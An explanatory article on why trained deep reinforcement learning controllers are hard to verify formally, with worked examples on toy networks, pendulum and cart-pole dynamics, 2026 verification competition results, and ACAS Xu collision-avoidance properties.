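# Why deep reinforcement learning agents are hard to verify formally

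## What it means to prove something about a deep reinforcement learning agent

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions. Researchers have trained such networks to control robots, drive cars, play games and manage internet traffic. Formal verification, an older branch of computer science, aims to prove mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely. Verifying a trained agent means proving that it never does a specified bad thing in any situation within a stated range.

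*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual procedure for formal verification. A verifier takes three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. It reports whether the property holds, and if not, it usually gives a counterexample, which is a concrete run in which the property fails. Engineers can normally write down all three inputs for a circuit, but for a neural network that steers a car through traffic, they may be unable to write even the environment model.

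Developers test these agents heavily, which is the obvious alternative to proof. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* that tests can expose flaws but cannot establish that there are none, even in scenarios that differ only slightly from the tested ones.

### The agent, the environment and the policy

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its environment's current state and selects an action. It then receives a new state and a reward, a number that scores the result.

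The standard mathematical form of this loop is the Markov decision process. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, build it from a set of time steps, a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent's return from time t is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

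g(t) = r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, postponing a reward by ten steps reduces its weight to about 35 per cent of what it was.

A policy maps states to actions, and training searches for a policy with the highest expected return. Because expected return is an average, a policy can score very well and still do something terrible once in ten thousand runs. A high score is therefore not enough for people who want to put the policy in a car or an aircraft.

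For small problems, a policy can be a table with one row per state, but larger problems soon have too many states for this. Landers and Doryab estimate that Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ states, and most robots have continuous states, such as angles and speeds, for which no finite table exists. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead of a table. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the network is an ordinary mathematical function, so one can try to prove things about it.

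### A query about one decision

Eliyahu and colleagues define a verification query as a network N, a condition P on its inputs, and a condition Q on its outputs. Q describes the outputs the designer does not want. The verifier searches for an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. If no such input exists, the answer is UNSAT (unsatisfiable) and the property holds. If one exists, the answer is SAT and x is a counterexample.

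*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives a typical example. A robot's policy reads distances from a laser scanner and scores three actions: forward, left and right. P describes every reading close to what the scanner would return for an obstacle straight ahead, allowing for sensor noise. Q is the condition that "forward" gets the top score.

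Real policies are too big to check by hand, but Eliyahu and colleagues supply a toy network that is not. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, four ReLU neurons in two layers, and one output y:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(−5x₁ + x₂ + 2)
- h₃ = ReLU(−2h₁ + 1)
- h₄ = ReLU(3h₁ − 3)
- y = h₃ − 2h₄

(The second layer also takes input from h₂. For every input worked through here h₂ is zero, so the formulas leave it out.)

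For the input (1, 1), h₁ = 4, h₂ = 0, h₃ = ReLU(−7) = 0, h₄ = 9, and y = −18. If a designer wanted y to be positive for every input, this single run shows that it is not. The answer is SAT, with (1, 1) as the counterexample.

Proving a property takes more work, because the proof has to cover infinitely many inputs. Let P be the condition that x₁ lies between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and let the bad outputs be those with y ≥ 0. Now go through the network with ranges in place of numbers:

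- x₁ + 2x₂ + 1 lies between 2 and 5, so h₁ does too.
- −5x₁ + x₂ + 2 is at most −2, so h₂ = 0 throughout.
- −2h₁ + 1 is at most −3, so h₃ = 0 throughout.
- 3h₁ − 3 lies between 3 and 12, so h₄ does too.
- y = −2h₄ therefore lies between −24 and −6.

No input in the box produces a bad output, so the answer is UNSAT. This short calculation covers every point of a continuous region, which no finite number of test runs could do.

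### Sound, complete and undecided

The range from −24 to −6 happens to be exact, but this kind of calculation usually returns a range that is too wide. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, two neurons that each copy x, and an output equal to one neuron minus the other. The true output is always 0. Range arithmetic treats the two neurons as unrelated, so it subtracts one range from 0 to 1 from another and returns the range from −1 to 1. This range is an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly some that it can't. Landers and Doryab warn that ignoring such dependencies can make the bounds far too wide.

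An over-approximated output set can still prove a policy safe or unsafe. Every real output lies inside the set, so if the set does not overlap the bad region, the policy is safe for all the inputs considered. If the whole set lies inside the bad region, every one of those inputs produces a bad output. If the set only partly overlaps the bad region, the result is inconclusive. Suppose that outputs above 0.5 are bad in the copying network. The computed range overlaps the bad region, even though no input produces a bad output. An apparent violation at 0.8 would be spurious, because the over-approximation includes that value but the network cannot produce it.

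The formal definition of this kind of check in Marzari and colleagues covers only the case where a set lies inside the bad region, and it makes this a necessary and sufficient condition for a violation. Under a literal reading, a policy with one bad input among millions of good ones would pass. The definition makes better sense as a sufficient condition, with the other two cases added.

When a query is undecided, the verifier can split the inputs and check each part separately. If the copying network's input range is cut at ½, the computed output range in each half shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5. Neither half exceeds 0.5, so the property holds. Branch and bound does this systematically, splitting again any piece the verifier can't settle. The leading tools all use some form of it.

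A verifier is sound if it never classifies an unsafe system as safe, and complete if it always gives a correct answer when allowed enough time. Range arithmetic without splitting is sound but incomplete.

SobolBox, an entrant in the annual contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), is an example of an unsound tool. It samples inputs and then searches for extreme outputs. The range it finds may be too narrow, so its developer describes its "property holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound. The contest's scoring reflects how seriously the field takes wrong answers, since a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

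### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. If we fix which case applies to each neuron, the whole network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check. But a network with n neurons can have as many as 2ⁿ combinations of cases to check.

The toy network has four neurons, so it has at most 16 combinations. On the box above, each neuron stayed in one condition, which left a single combination and the formula y = −6x₁ − 12x₂. (At (1, 1) this gives −18, as before.) Small input regions are often easy to verify for this reason. As the region grows, more neurons can switch, so there are more combinations to check.

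Probably no efficient method works for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it. Finding one, or ruling all of them out, is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and every known exact method takes exponential time on some networks. Some practical cases remain feasible, and the paper also introduced a solver that handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. Both the proof and the solver address only a single decision by a single network.

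### From one decision to a whole run

The checks described so far are single-decision checks, which show that one run of the network gives an acceptable output for every input in a set. But an agent makes thousands of decisions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. A closed-loop check covers the policy and its environment together over many steps.

A policy can pass a check on every single decision and still fail over a sequence of decisions. Suppose a check shows that no single steering command moves a car more than 2 centimetres away from the centre of its lane. If the errors all point the same way, 50 commands can still put the car a metre off. Marzari and colleagues make the general point that a policy's own actions shape which states it meets, so errors can accumulate until the agent reaches a state its developers never tested. A policy can therefore fail over time even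 if it acts acceptably in every state they did test.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the closed loop as one equation:

next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here x is the current state, u(x) is the network's output, F describes how the system moves by itself, and B describes how the network's output affects the system. The term ε is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, known only to lie within certain limits, and δ is the length of a time step. The system is safe if, from every allowed starting state, it reaches a goal region within the horizon (the number of steps the proof covers) and never enters an unsafe region on the way.

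One way to check several steps is to copy the network, as Eliyahu and colleagues do with their toy network. They assume that both inputs stay between −1 and 1, and that the environment raises them by at most ½ per step after a positive output and lowers them by at most ½ after any other output. To check whether y can reach 10 within three steps, they put three copies of the network side by side and add constraints that tie each copy's inputs to the inputs and output of the copy before it. This increases the number of neurons from four to twelve, which raises the number of combinations from 16 to 4,096.

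Checking k steps of a network with n neurons requires k copies of the network, or k·n neurons, so the worst case grows from 2ⁿ combinations to 2ᵏⁿ. Aurora, a policy that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet, has only 48 neurons. One decision has at most 2⁴⁸ combinations, about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, and ten decisions have up to 2⁴⁸⁰, about 3 × 10¹⁴⁴. Solvers discard most combinations in bulk, so they don't check every one, but a faster computer does little to offset this growth. Other tools avoid the copies by tracking a whole set of states forward one step at a time, but their results are less precise.

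Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that a search limited to k steps can find violations but cannot prove that longer runs contain none, and many real systems run for a very long time or never stop. A proof with no time limit needs something more, such as a certificate, which is a function of the state whose checked properties imply safety for as long as the system runs.

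### Three obstacles

Network size and the number of steps are only part of the difficulty. Three obstacles recur whenever someone tries to verify a particular agent.

Continuous states and actions are one obstacle to proof. A pendulum's angle can take infinitely many values, so a verifier has to reason about sets of states instead of checking each one. The sets that computers handle easily, such as boxes, rarely fit the true set of states, so the verifier uses a larger set that also includes extra states. In a closed loop, the extra states from one step carry into the next. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with a spacecraft approaching another. Simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set that the tool CORA computed (its over-approximation of all the states the craft could get into) "explodes over time". The verdict stayed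 at unknown because the approximation had become too coarse to show whether the controller was safe.

Complex and varied environments are also an obstacle, because a closed-loop proof relies on a model of the environment and does not cover anything the model leaves out. Seshia and colleagues give the example of rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. The traditional remedy is to use a model that allows more behaviour than can really occur. This keeps the proof sound, but in traffic it would probably produce too many spurious counterexamples for verification to be useful.

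Eliyahu and colleagues stress that reinforcement learning adds a complication because the agent often trains in one Markov decision process and works in another. For example, developers train internet controllers on emulated networks and then expect them to cope with real ones. The problem is still open, and a 2026 review of the field, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, lists correct and useful abstractions of the learning environment among the current challenges for reinforcement learning.

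The remaining obstacle is that the agent is part of a larger system. Sensors feed the policy, other code processes its outputs, and engineers often add rules that override it where they do not trust it. Eliyahu and colleagues caution that their negative results concern the network, and that some of the systems they studied already contain such overrides. A flaw in the network may therefore never affect what the system does, and a faulty sensor may cause a failure even if the network has no flaws. Seshia and colleagues wrote in 2017 that engineers had theories for composing verified parts of digital circuits and embedded systems, but none yet for systems with learned parts.

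Integration problems extend to arithmetic, because many verifiers reason about real numbers while the running network rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for counterexamples so close to the boundary that rounding determines whether they count as violations.

### The tools in 2026

Marzari and colleagues call single-decision tools the most mature class in the field, and results from the VNN-COMP competition support this. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets of problems, with 3,618 queries in standard file formats. The largest network had 138 million parameters. Second place went to vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Because verifiers can have bugs, the organisers also include problems whose correct answers are known in advance.

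The figure of 138 million calls for some caution, because that network classifies images and some of its queries alter only a single pixel. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, and even the best tools can fail to settle checks on a single decision. Before the competition, the proposer of one benchmark ran the eventual winner, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 queries about much smaller image classifiers. About 5 per cent remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

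A few of the competition's problems combine the policy, the environment and a safety certificate in one network, so that a tool designed to check one decision at a time can check a property of the whole loop. In one set, cersyve, the networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and the systems have two to six state variables. These sizes are a better indication of what verifiers can handle when the environment is included.

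Closed-loop verification tools are much less advanced. Akinwande and colleagues call scalability "the central obstacle" to closed-loop verification. They compared six tools, including their own, on 12 problems with horizons of 10 to 50 steps. Their tool solved ten, including four for which it computed the reachable set but the property turned out to be false. No tool settled the other two, a quadrotor drone and the spacecraft.

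Progress is also hard to measure. The friendly competition that Sasaki and colleagues report on has run eight times and has a shared set of 12 closed-loop benchmarks. Marzari and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they say that checks over many steps lack standardised benchmarks, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements over time. Still, only four tools took part in the competition in 2026, and the organisers deliberately do not rank them. The benchmark descriptions mention reinforcement learning for only two of the 12, the spacecraft and a small navigation robot. Several of the other controllers learned by imitating an existing controller.

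Results on the same benchmark can also differ with how the physics is modeled. CORA reached no verdict on the quadrotor in the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues, which used discrete time steps, but verified it in 33 seconds in the 2026 friendly competition, which used continuous time.

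## Continuous states in pendulum and cart-pole controllers

An inverted pendulum is a rod that pivots at its lower end, with a motor at the pivot that has to keep it upright. It is one of the smallest tasks on which researchers try out verification tools, and it is already hard. Two numbers describe its state: the angle θ from upright, in radians, and the angular speed ω. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use these equations of motion:

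- rate of change of θ = ω
- rate of change of ω = (g/l)·sin θ + a/(m·l²)

Here g is 9.81, the length l and the mass m are both 1, and a is the motor's torque, which can take any value from −15 to 15. The sine term represents gravity, which pulls the rod further from upright. The policy takes θ and ω as inputs and outputs a.

A typical safety property would be that if the rod starts between 0.09 and 0.11 radians from upright, moving at no more than 0.01 radians per second, it stays within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright for 3 seconds.

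In the cart-pole task, the pole stands on a cart and the policy pushes the cart along a track. The state now has four numbers, because the cart's position and speed v also matter. Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, a paper from 2023, use the standard cart-pole physics, which comes down to:

- T = (a + 0.05·ω²·sin θ)/1.1
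- rate of change of ω = (9.8·sin θ − T·cos θ) / (0.5·(4/3 − 0.1·cos²θ/1.1))
- rate of change of v = T − 0.05·(rate of change of ω)·cos θ/1.1

The angle enters the second formula four times, counting the one inside T. Repetition like this is bad news for range arithmetic.

### What tests miss between the points

A ReLU network can have a fault that lies between two test points. With z = 1000·(θ − 0.052), the expression 30·(ReLU(z) − 2·ReLU(z − 1) + ReLU(z − 2)) is zero except between 0.052 and 0.054 radians, where it rises to 30 and falls back to zero. Adding these three neurons to a good policy would change a torque of −15 to +15 at 0.053 radians. Testing the policy at every hundredth of a radian would not detect the change.

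Testing a finite set of angles can show that the torque stays within its limit at every angle between them, if there is a known bound on how fast the torque changes. Suppose it changes by at most 50 units per radian. If the tests are 0.01 radians apart, every angle is within 0.005 radians of a tested one, so its torque is within 0.25 units of a tested value. If every tested torque is more than 0.25 units inside the limit, the torque at the angles in between is also within the limit.

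Multiplying the norms of any ReLU network's weight matrices gives a bound of this kind, but it is often far larger than the network's actual maximum slope. The spike above has a slope of 30,000 per radian, and a bound that large would require tests every 0.000017 radians to get the same margin.

### Counting cells and actions

Instead of testing points, a verifier can divide the state space into cells and reason about each cell as a whole. With 100 intervals per dimension, this gives 10⁴ cells for a pendulum, 10⁸ for a cart-pole, and 10²⁴ for a quadrotor drone with a 12-dimensional state. A computer that checked a million cells per second would finish the pendulum in a hundredth of a second and the cart-pole in under two minutes, but would need about 30 billion years for the drone.

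Continuous actions also make verification harder because the verifier cannot check each action separately. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study a pendulum with only three actions: push left, push right or do nothing. Their verifier can work out where each action leads, and six decisions allow at most 3⁶ = 729 action sequences. When the torque can be any number from −15 to 15, the verifier cannot list every action and has to track a range of torques along with the range of states. Rounding the torque to a few fixed values would make it possible to list the actions again, but the proof would then apply only to a controller that rounds in the same way.

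### Two steps by hand

A small made-up policy for the pendulum shows what happens to a set of states in a closed loop. It has two ReLU neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(1 + 6θ + ω)
- h₂ = ReLU(1 + θ)
- a = −5h₁ + 10h₂ − 5

Near upright both neurons stay positive, and the policy simplifies to a = −20θ − 5ω, a sensible rule that pushes against both the tilt and the motion. The verifier does not get to use this simplification. Let the policy act every 0.1 seconds, and approximate the motion in between by:

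- new θ = θ + 0.1·ω
- new ω = ω + 0.1·(9.81·sin θ + a)

In the safety property's box, θ ranges from 0.09 to 0.11 and ω from −0.01 to 0.01. Range arithmetic puts h₁ between 1.53 and 1.67 and h₂ between 1.09 and 1.11, so the torque a lies between −2.45 and −1.55. The actual torques range only from −2.25 to −1.75. The computed range is wider because θ feeds both neurons, and range arithmetic allows it to be 0.11 in one and 0.09 in the other at the same time.

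Applying range arithmetic to the dynamics adds further error. To find the highest possible new speed, it combines the strongest gravity, at θ = 0.11, with the weakest corrective torque, at θ = 0.09, although no single state has both. The computed range for the new speed is 0.13 wide. Of this, about 0.03 is real, 0.04 comes from the network's error and 0.06 from the dynamics.

The second step starts from the enlarged box and repeats both mistakes:

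| | Computed angle | Computed speed | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.090 to 0.110 | −0.010 to 0.010 | −0.010 to 0.010 |
| After one step | 0.089 to 0.111 | −0.167 to −0.037 | −0.117 to −0.087 |
| After two steps | 0.072 to 0.108 | −0.306 to 0.000 | −0.170 to −0.136 |

After two steps the computed speed range is nine times too wide. The box then roughly doubles in width with every step, and at the sixth step the computed angle runs from about −0.23 to 0.28, beyond the safe limit on both sides. The rod actually drifts smoothly back to upright from every state in the starting box, so the property is true, but the verifier can only return "unknown" 0.6 seconds into the 3-second period.

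The step formula only approximates the rod's motion, because the rod keeps moving between decisions. A proof about the continuous motion would have to widen the box further to cover the approximation error.

### Splitting the box, or keeping track of it

Cutting the starting box in half along each dimension gives four smaller boxes. If the verifier handles them separately, the combined speed range after one step is −0.142 to −0.062. Its width falls from 0.13 to 0.08, which removes about half the excess.

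However, the width doubles with every step, so halving each side of the box adds only about one more step and requires four times as many boxes. Covering all 30 steps this way would take more than 10¹⁴ boxes. Each round of halving multiplies the number of boxes by 16 for a cart-pole and by 4,096 for the 12-dimensional drone. Real tools use better splitting strategies, but Marzari and colleagues note that the number of pieces can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

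A better remedy is to track how each quantity depends on the starting state. The starting box is θ = 0.1 + 0.01p and ω = 0.01q, where p and q each lie between −1 and 1. The torque is then −2 − 0.2p − 0.05q, and the new speed is −0.102 − 0.0102p + 0.005q, plus an error of less than 0.00001 from approximating the sine with a straight line. Because p and q keep the same values in every expression, the calculation excludes combinations of angle, speed and torque that cannot occur together, and the resulting speed range is almost exact.

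A set in this form, a centre plus multiples of a few shared variables, is a zonotope. The tool CORA uses zonotopes, and Wendl and colleagues describe how to pass one through a network. Weighted sums cause no error. A ReLU neuron causes error only when its input could be either positive or negative. For example, if the input x lies between −1 and 1, the tool replaces ReLU(x) with 0.5x plus an unknown amount between 0 and 0.5. That unknown amount becomes a new variable alongside p and q. A larger network or a larger box leads to more neurons whose input could have either sign, so the set gains more variables and more error.

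### A limit that no tool can remove

Tian and colleagues model a trained agent as a hybrid system, which mixes continuous motion with sudden changes. The pendulum swings continuously, and the policy resets the torque at the end of each time step.

Reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every hybrid system and every unsafe region, whether the system ever enters that region. This is because a hybrid system can simulate a computer. For example, it can store a count n as the value 1/2ⁿ of a continuous variable and update it with each sudden change. A program that settled every reachability question could therefore determine whether any piece of software ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

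No verifier can be sound, work on every hybrid system and never have to answer "unknown". A proof for a particular pendulum is still possible, and a certificate can sometimes cover a run of unlimited length, with no need to compute a reachable set. Most researchers over-approximate the reachable set over a fixed horizon. Others change the policy so that the over-approximation stays small.

### Training on boxes instead of points

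In *Learning on Abstract Domains*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) remove the network's error by changing the network's input. They divide the state space into boxes and give the network the bounds of the current box instead of the exact state, so it outputs the same action everywhere in the box. To verify the result, a program runs the network once per box and works out where the dynamics take that box under that action.

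The paper's example is a car that has to climb out of a valley. One box of the grid covers positions from 0 to 0.2 and speeds from 0 to 0.02. In the example, one action from this box leads to positions between 0.11 and 0.39 and speeds between 0.015 and 0.025. This range overlaps four boxes, so the program records four possible successors. Repeating this for every reachable box gives a finite map of everything the system might do. A standard model checker, a program that searches such maps exhaustively, can then test properties beyond safety, such as whether the car eventually reaches the top.

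Jin and colleagues found that smaller boxes give better policies but take more computation to verify. The same group later automated the choice of box size through refinement. Training starts on a coarse grid, the model checker looks for boxes where the property might fail, and the program splits those boxes before training resumes. It splits them only along the variables that appear in the property, because halving a box along all n dimensions would produce 2ⁿ boxes.

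On six control tasks, including a pendulum and a cart-pole, every network trained this way passed its checks. A leading reachability tool verified only 8 of 16 cases with conventionally trained networks, partly because it did not support some of the properties.

The method makes control less precise because the policy cannot respond to differences within a box. The dynamics still cause over-approximation, so the method splits some boxes to rule out failures that cannot happen. It also still relies on a grid, so the number of cells can grow rapidly with the number of state variables. Researchers have applied much the same idea to aircraft, calling it state quantization.

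### A linear rule in each box

Tian and colleagues also use boxes, but let the action vary within each one. Their network outputs coefficients for each box, which define the action as a linear function of the exact state. In one box of a two-dimensional example, the trained rule is roughly a = −0.17 − 1.74x₁ − 1.82x₂. After training, a program extracts the rule for each box and discards the network. The rules are exactly equivalent to the network, so the only error left to control comes from the dynamics.

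Tian and colleagues needed 16 boxes with linear rules to reach the target reward on the cart-pole, compared with 254 boxes with a constant action in each. Training took about 6 per cent longer than for an ordinary network.

Their tool, LinCon, verified all 26 test cases, while Polar and Verisig 2.0 verified 20 and 9 on ordinary networks. On the cart-pole, accumulated error stopped both of those tools after 20 steps, while LinCon finished in 151 seconds. On a 12-dimensional quadrotor, LinCon completed 15 steps in under 18 minutes, compared with two steps in two hours for the other tools.

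LinCon's largest speedup was 438 times, on a three-dimensional task where LinCon took 3.29 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 1,443 seconds on a single core. The largest speedup was 58 times when Verisig 2.0 used 20 cores, and 55 times against Polar.

These comparisons are between different policies, since LinCon verified controllers that were easier to verify and earned similar rewards, rather than verifying the rivals' networks faster. For the quadrotor, a single box was enough, so the verified controller was one linear formula per motor command over the whole state space. This usefully shows that the task doesn't need a complicated policy, but it is weaker evidence that the method would cope with a 12-dimensional task that does need many boxes. The rules can also disagree at the edges between boxes, so the action may jump there, although added noise reduced rewards about as much as it did for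 ordinary networks.

### Penalizing wide sets during training

Wendl and colleagues change the training objective but keep the network's structure. Around each state that the agent visits, they place a small box representing possible sensor error. They pass the box through the policy as a zonotope, which gives a set of possible actions. Training then improves the action at the centre of the set and penalizes the set's width. The penalty uses the logarithm of the width, so halving a narrow set reduces it by as much as halving a wide one. Small changes in the resulting policy's input cause only small changes in its actions, so less error enters the control loop at each step.

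The measure was a guaranteed minimum reward, computed from the worst state in the reachable set at each moment. Across the benchmarks, which include the pendulum, set-based training produced agents that could be verified under sensor errors up to 9 times larger than with the other training methods. Some of those methods train the network against simulated attacks on its inputs. This helped against those attacks, but the guaranteed reward was no better than with ordinary training.

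The set-trained agent was also faster to verify, both with CORA, the group's own tool, and with CROWN-Reach. In a task where a robot drives around an obstacle, CORA took 423 seconds for the ordinary agent and 2 seconds for the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach took 130 and 21 seconds, respectively. JuliaReach and NNV verified only the set-trained agent, and NNV took 1,903 seconds.

The most robust version of Wendl and colleagues' one-dimensional quadrotor controller is more cautious and reaches its goal more slowly. Such policies can also do worse than ordinary ones when the sensors are accurate. Training the pendulum controller took 1.6 to 4.2 times as long, depending on the variant. The training doesn't guarantee anything by itself, so someone still has to verify the finished agent. For a simulated one-legged hopping robot, Wendl and colleagues could show better results only in tests, because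 they knew of no tool that could compute its reachable set.

### Policies that act at random

Some policies choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. This can help an agent that faces an opponent or cannot observe everything it needs to. Such policies are usually not certain to be safe, so Bacci and Parker (2022) compute an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps.

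The policy's action probabilities may vary within a box. For example, it might push left with probability 0.2 at one corner and 0.6 at another. The verifier therefore records a range of probabilities for each action, and splits the box if the range is too wide. It then calculates the highest chance of reaching a failure state that these ranges allow. The true chance cannot be higher, but it may be much lower.

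When the pendulum with three actions started within 0.05 of upright in both angle and speed, its probability of failing within six steps was at most 0.057, or about one run in 18. The calculation took about 70 minutes. Bacci and Parker had to accept probability ranges up to 0.5 wide because narrower ones exceeded their three-hour time limit.

The shape of the sets can matter more than their number. For one safe policy that keeps a ball bouncing, sets with sides parallel to the axes gave a failure limit of 0.63 after 30 minutes, while octagons, which also allow diagonal sides, gave a limit of 0 after 33 minutes. A high limit may therefore result from a poor choice of shape rather than an unsafe agent.

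Randomness can also come from the hardware. Bacci and Parker's earlier paper, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analysed policies that always choose the same action in a given state, but with a motor fault that carries out the action twice with probability 0.2. The analysis covered seven steps on both tasks. The pendulum needed up to 225,000 abstract states and about 50 minutes, while the cart-pole needed about 75,000 states and 30 minutes, even though it has more dimensions.

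The guarantees in both papers fall short of certainty, exclude continuous actions and, most importantly, cover only a short time. Training runs in the earlier paper lasted up to 1,000 steps, but its guarantee covers seven.

### Mapping every unsafe input

Another approach is to locate a policy's faults as well as check whether it has any, so that developers can retrain it for those situations or hand control to something else. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that try to find every input in a region for which the policy chooses an unsafe action. Solving this problem exactly is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, which experts believe is harder than finding one.

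Their survey compares an exact method with three approximate ones. On VCAS, a network that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, the exact method took 6,352 seconds, while the approximate method RF-ProVe found 90.5 per cent of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds. The survey gives no exact results for the other three tasks: the cart-pole, a lunar lander that must touch down gently, and Dubins rejoin, in which one aircraft joins another in formation.

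| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.48% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 75.5% in 32.37 s | 76.47% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | 75.1% in 85.42 s | 76.51% in 12.2 s | 75.63% in 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 78.7% in 656.47 s | 85.02% in 260.23 s | 90.08% in 66 s |

PREMAP had no approximation error, and the other two had errors of 0.5 per cent or less. The figures come from earlier work by Marzari, who helped develop ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe.

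A map that covers 76 per cent of the unsafe inputs is a good guide for retraining, but it cannot show that a policy is safe, because the unsafe inputs it misses could still cause a failure. All of these figures also concern single decisions. They cover states in which the cart-pole policy would push the wrong way, but not whether the cart ever reaches those states or whether the next push would correct the mistake.

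## Aircraft collision avoidance networks that pass single-decision checks and still collide

ACAS Xu, the version of Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft, advises an aircraft when to turn to avoid another. Researchers have proved properties of single decisions by an early prototype and have also searched whole encounters for collisions. The proofs and the searches give very different impressions of how safe the system is.

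The prototype did not learn by trial and error. Its designers described encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process and solved it by dynamic programming, which calculates the best action in every state from a known model. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the rule for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, two simplified open-source systems inspired by early ACAS X prototypes. Every advisory a in every state s has a score Q(s, a), which starts at zero. A program then updates the scores again and again:

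Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · (sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) · best score in s′)

Each score becomes the immediate reward R plus the discounted average of the best score available one step later. Once the scores converge, the policy is to pick the advisory with the best score.

For ACAS Xu, this produced a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for aircraft computers. The latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Engineers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores, which cut the storage to under 3 megabytes. Like many deep reinforcement learning policies, these networks take in a state and score each action, so they are just as hard to verify. They have become the field's standard benchmark.

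### Seven inputs and 45 networks

The prototype uses seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- τ, the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

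The first five variables go into a network. The last two, τ and the previous advisory, determine which network runs. Nine values of τ and five possible previous advisories give 45 networks, each with 6 layers of 50 ReLU neurons.

The networks score five possible advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses again every second, so one encounter can involve more than a hundred decisions and several different networks.

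### A proof that comes a second too late

*Reluplex* set out ten single-decision properties for these networks. The third concerns an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, in which case the network should order a turn. Its input condition has these ranges:

- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder is within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead.
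- The intruder's heading is within about 0.04 radians of head-on.
- The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

An output violates the property if "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. The solver took just under eight hours in total to prove that this never happens in any of the 42 networks to which the property applies.

But at those speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. A strong turn moves an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The system has to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally after losing vertical separation. If they are at the same altitude, every state covered by the property leads to a near mid-air collision whatever the network outputs, so the proof is correct but the turn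 it guarantees comes far too late to prevent one.

Choosing a greater distance would not fix this. The property doesn't specify which way to turn or require the next decision to continue the turn, so a network that alternated between left and right every second would pass. Julian and Kochenderfer describe such properties as "only sanity checks", and they found a similar problem in VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. When they allowed the pilot to respond three seconds late, the network could keep reversing its advice, and their analysis could no longer rule out a collision. Adding a rule against reversing the advice more than once solved this.

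The other properties gave mixed results. The second requires that the "clear of conflict" advisory never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so the fault was in the property. The eighth also failed, and its counterexample showed a real disagreement between a network and the original table. The seventh requires that one network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. It covers almost the whole input range, and the solver timed out.

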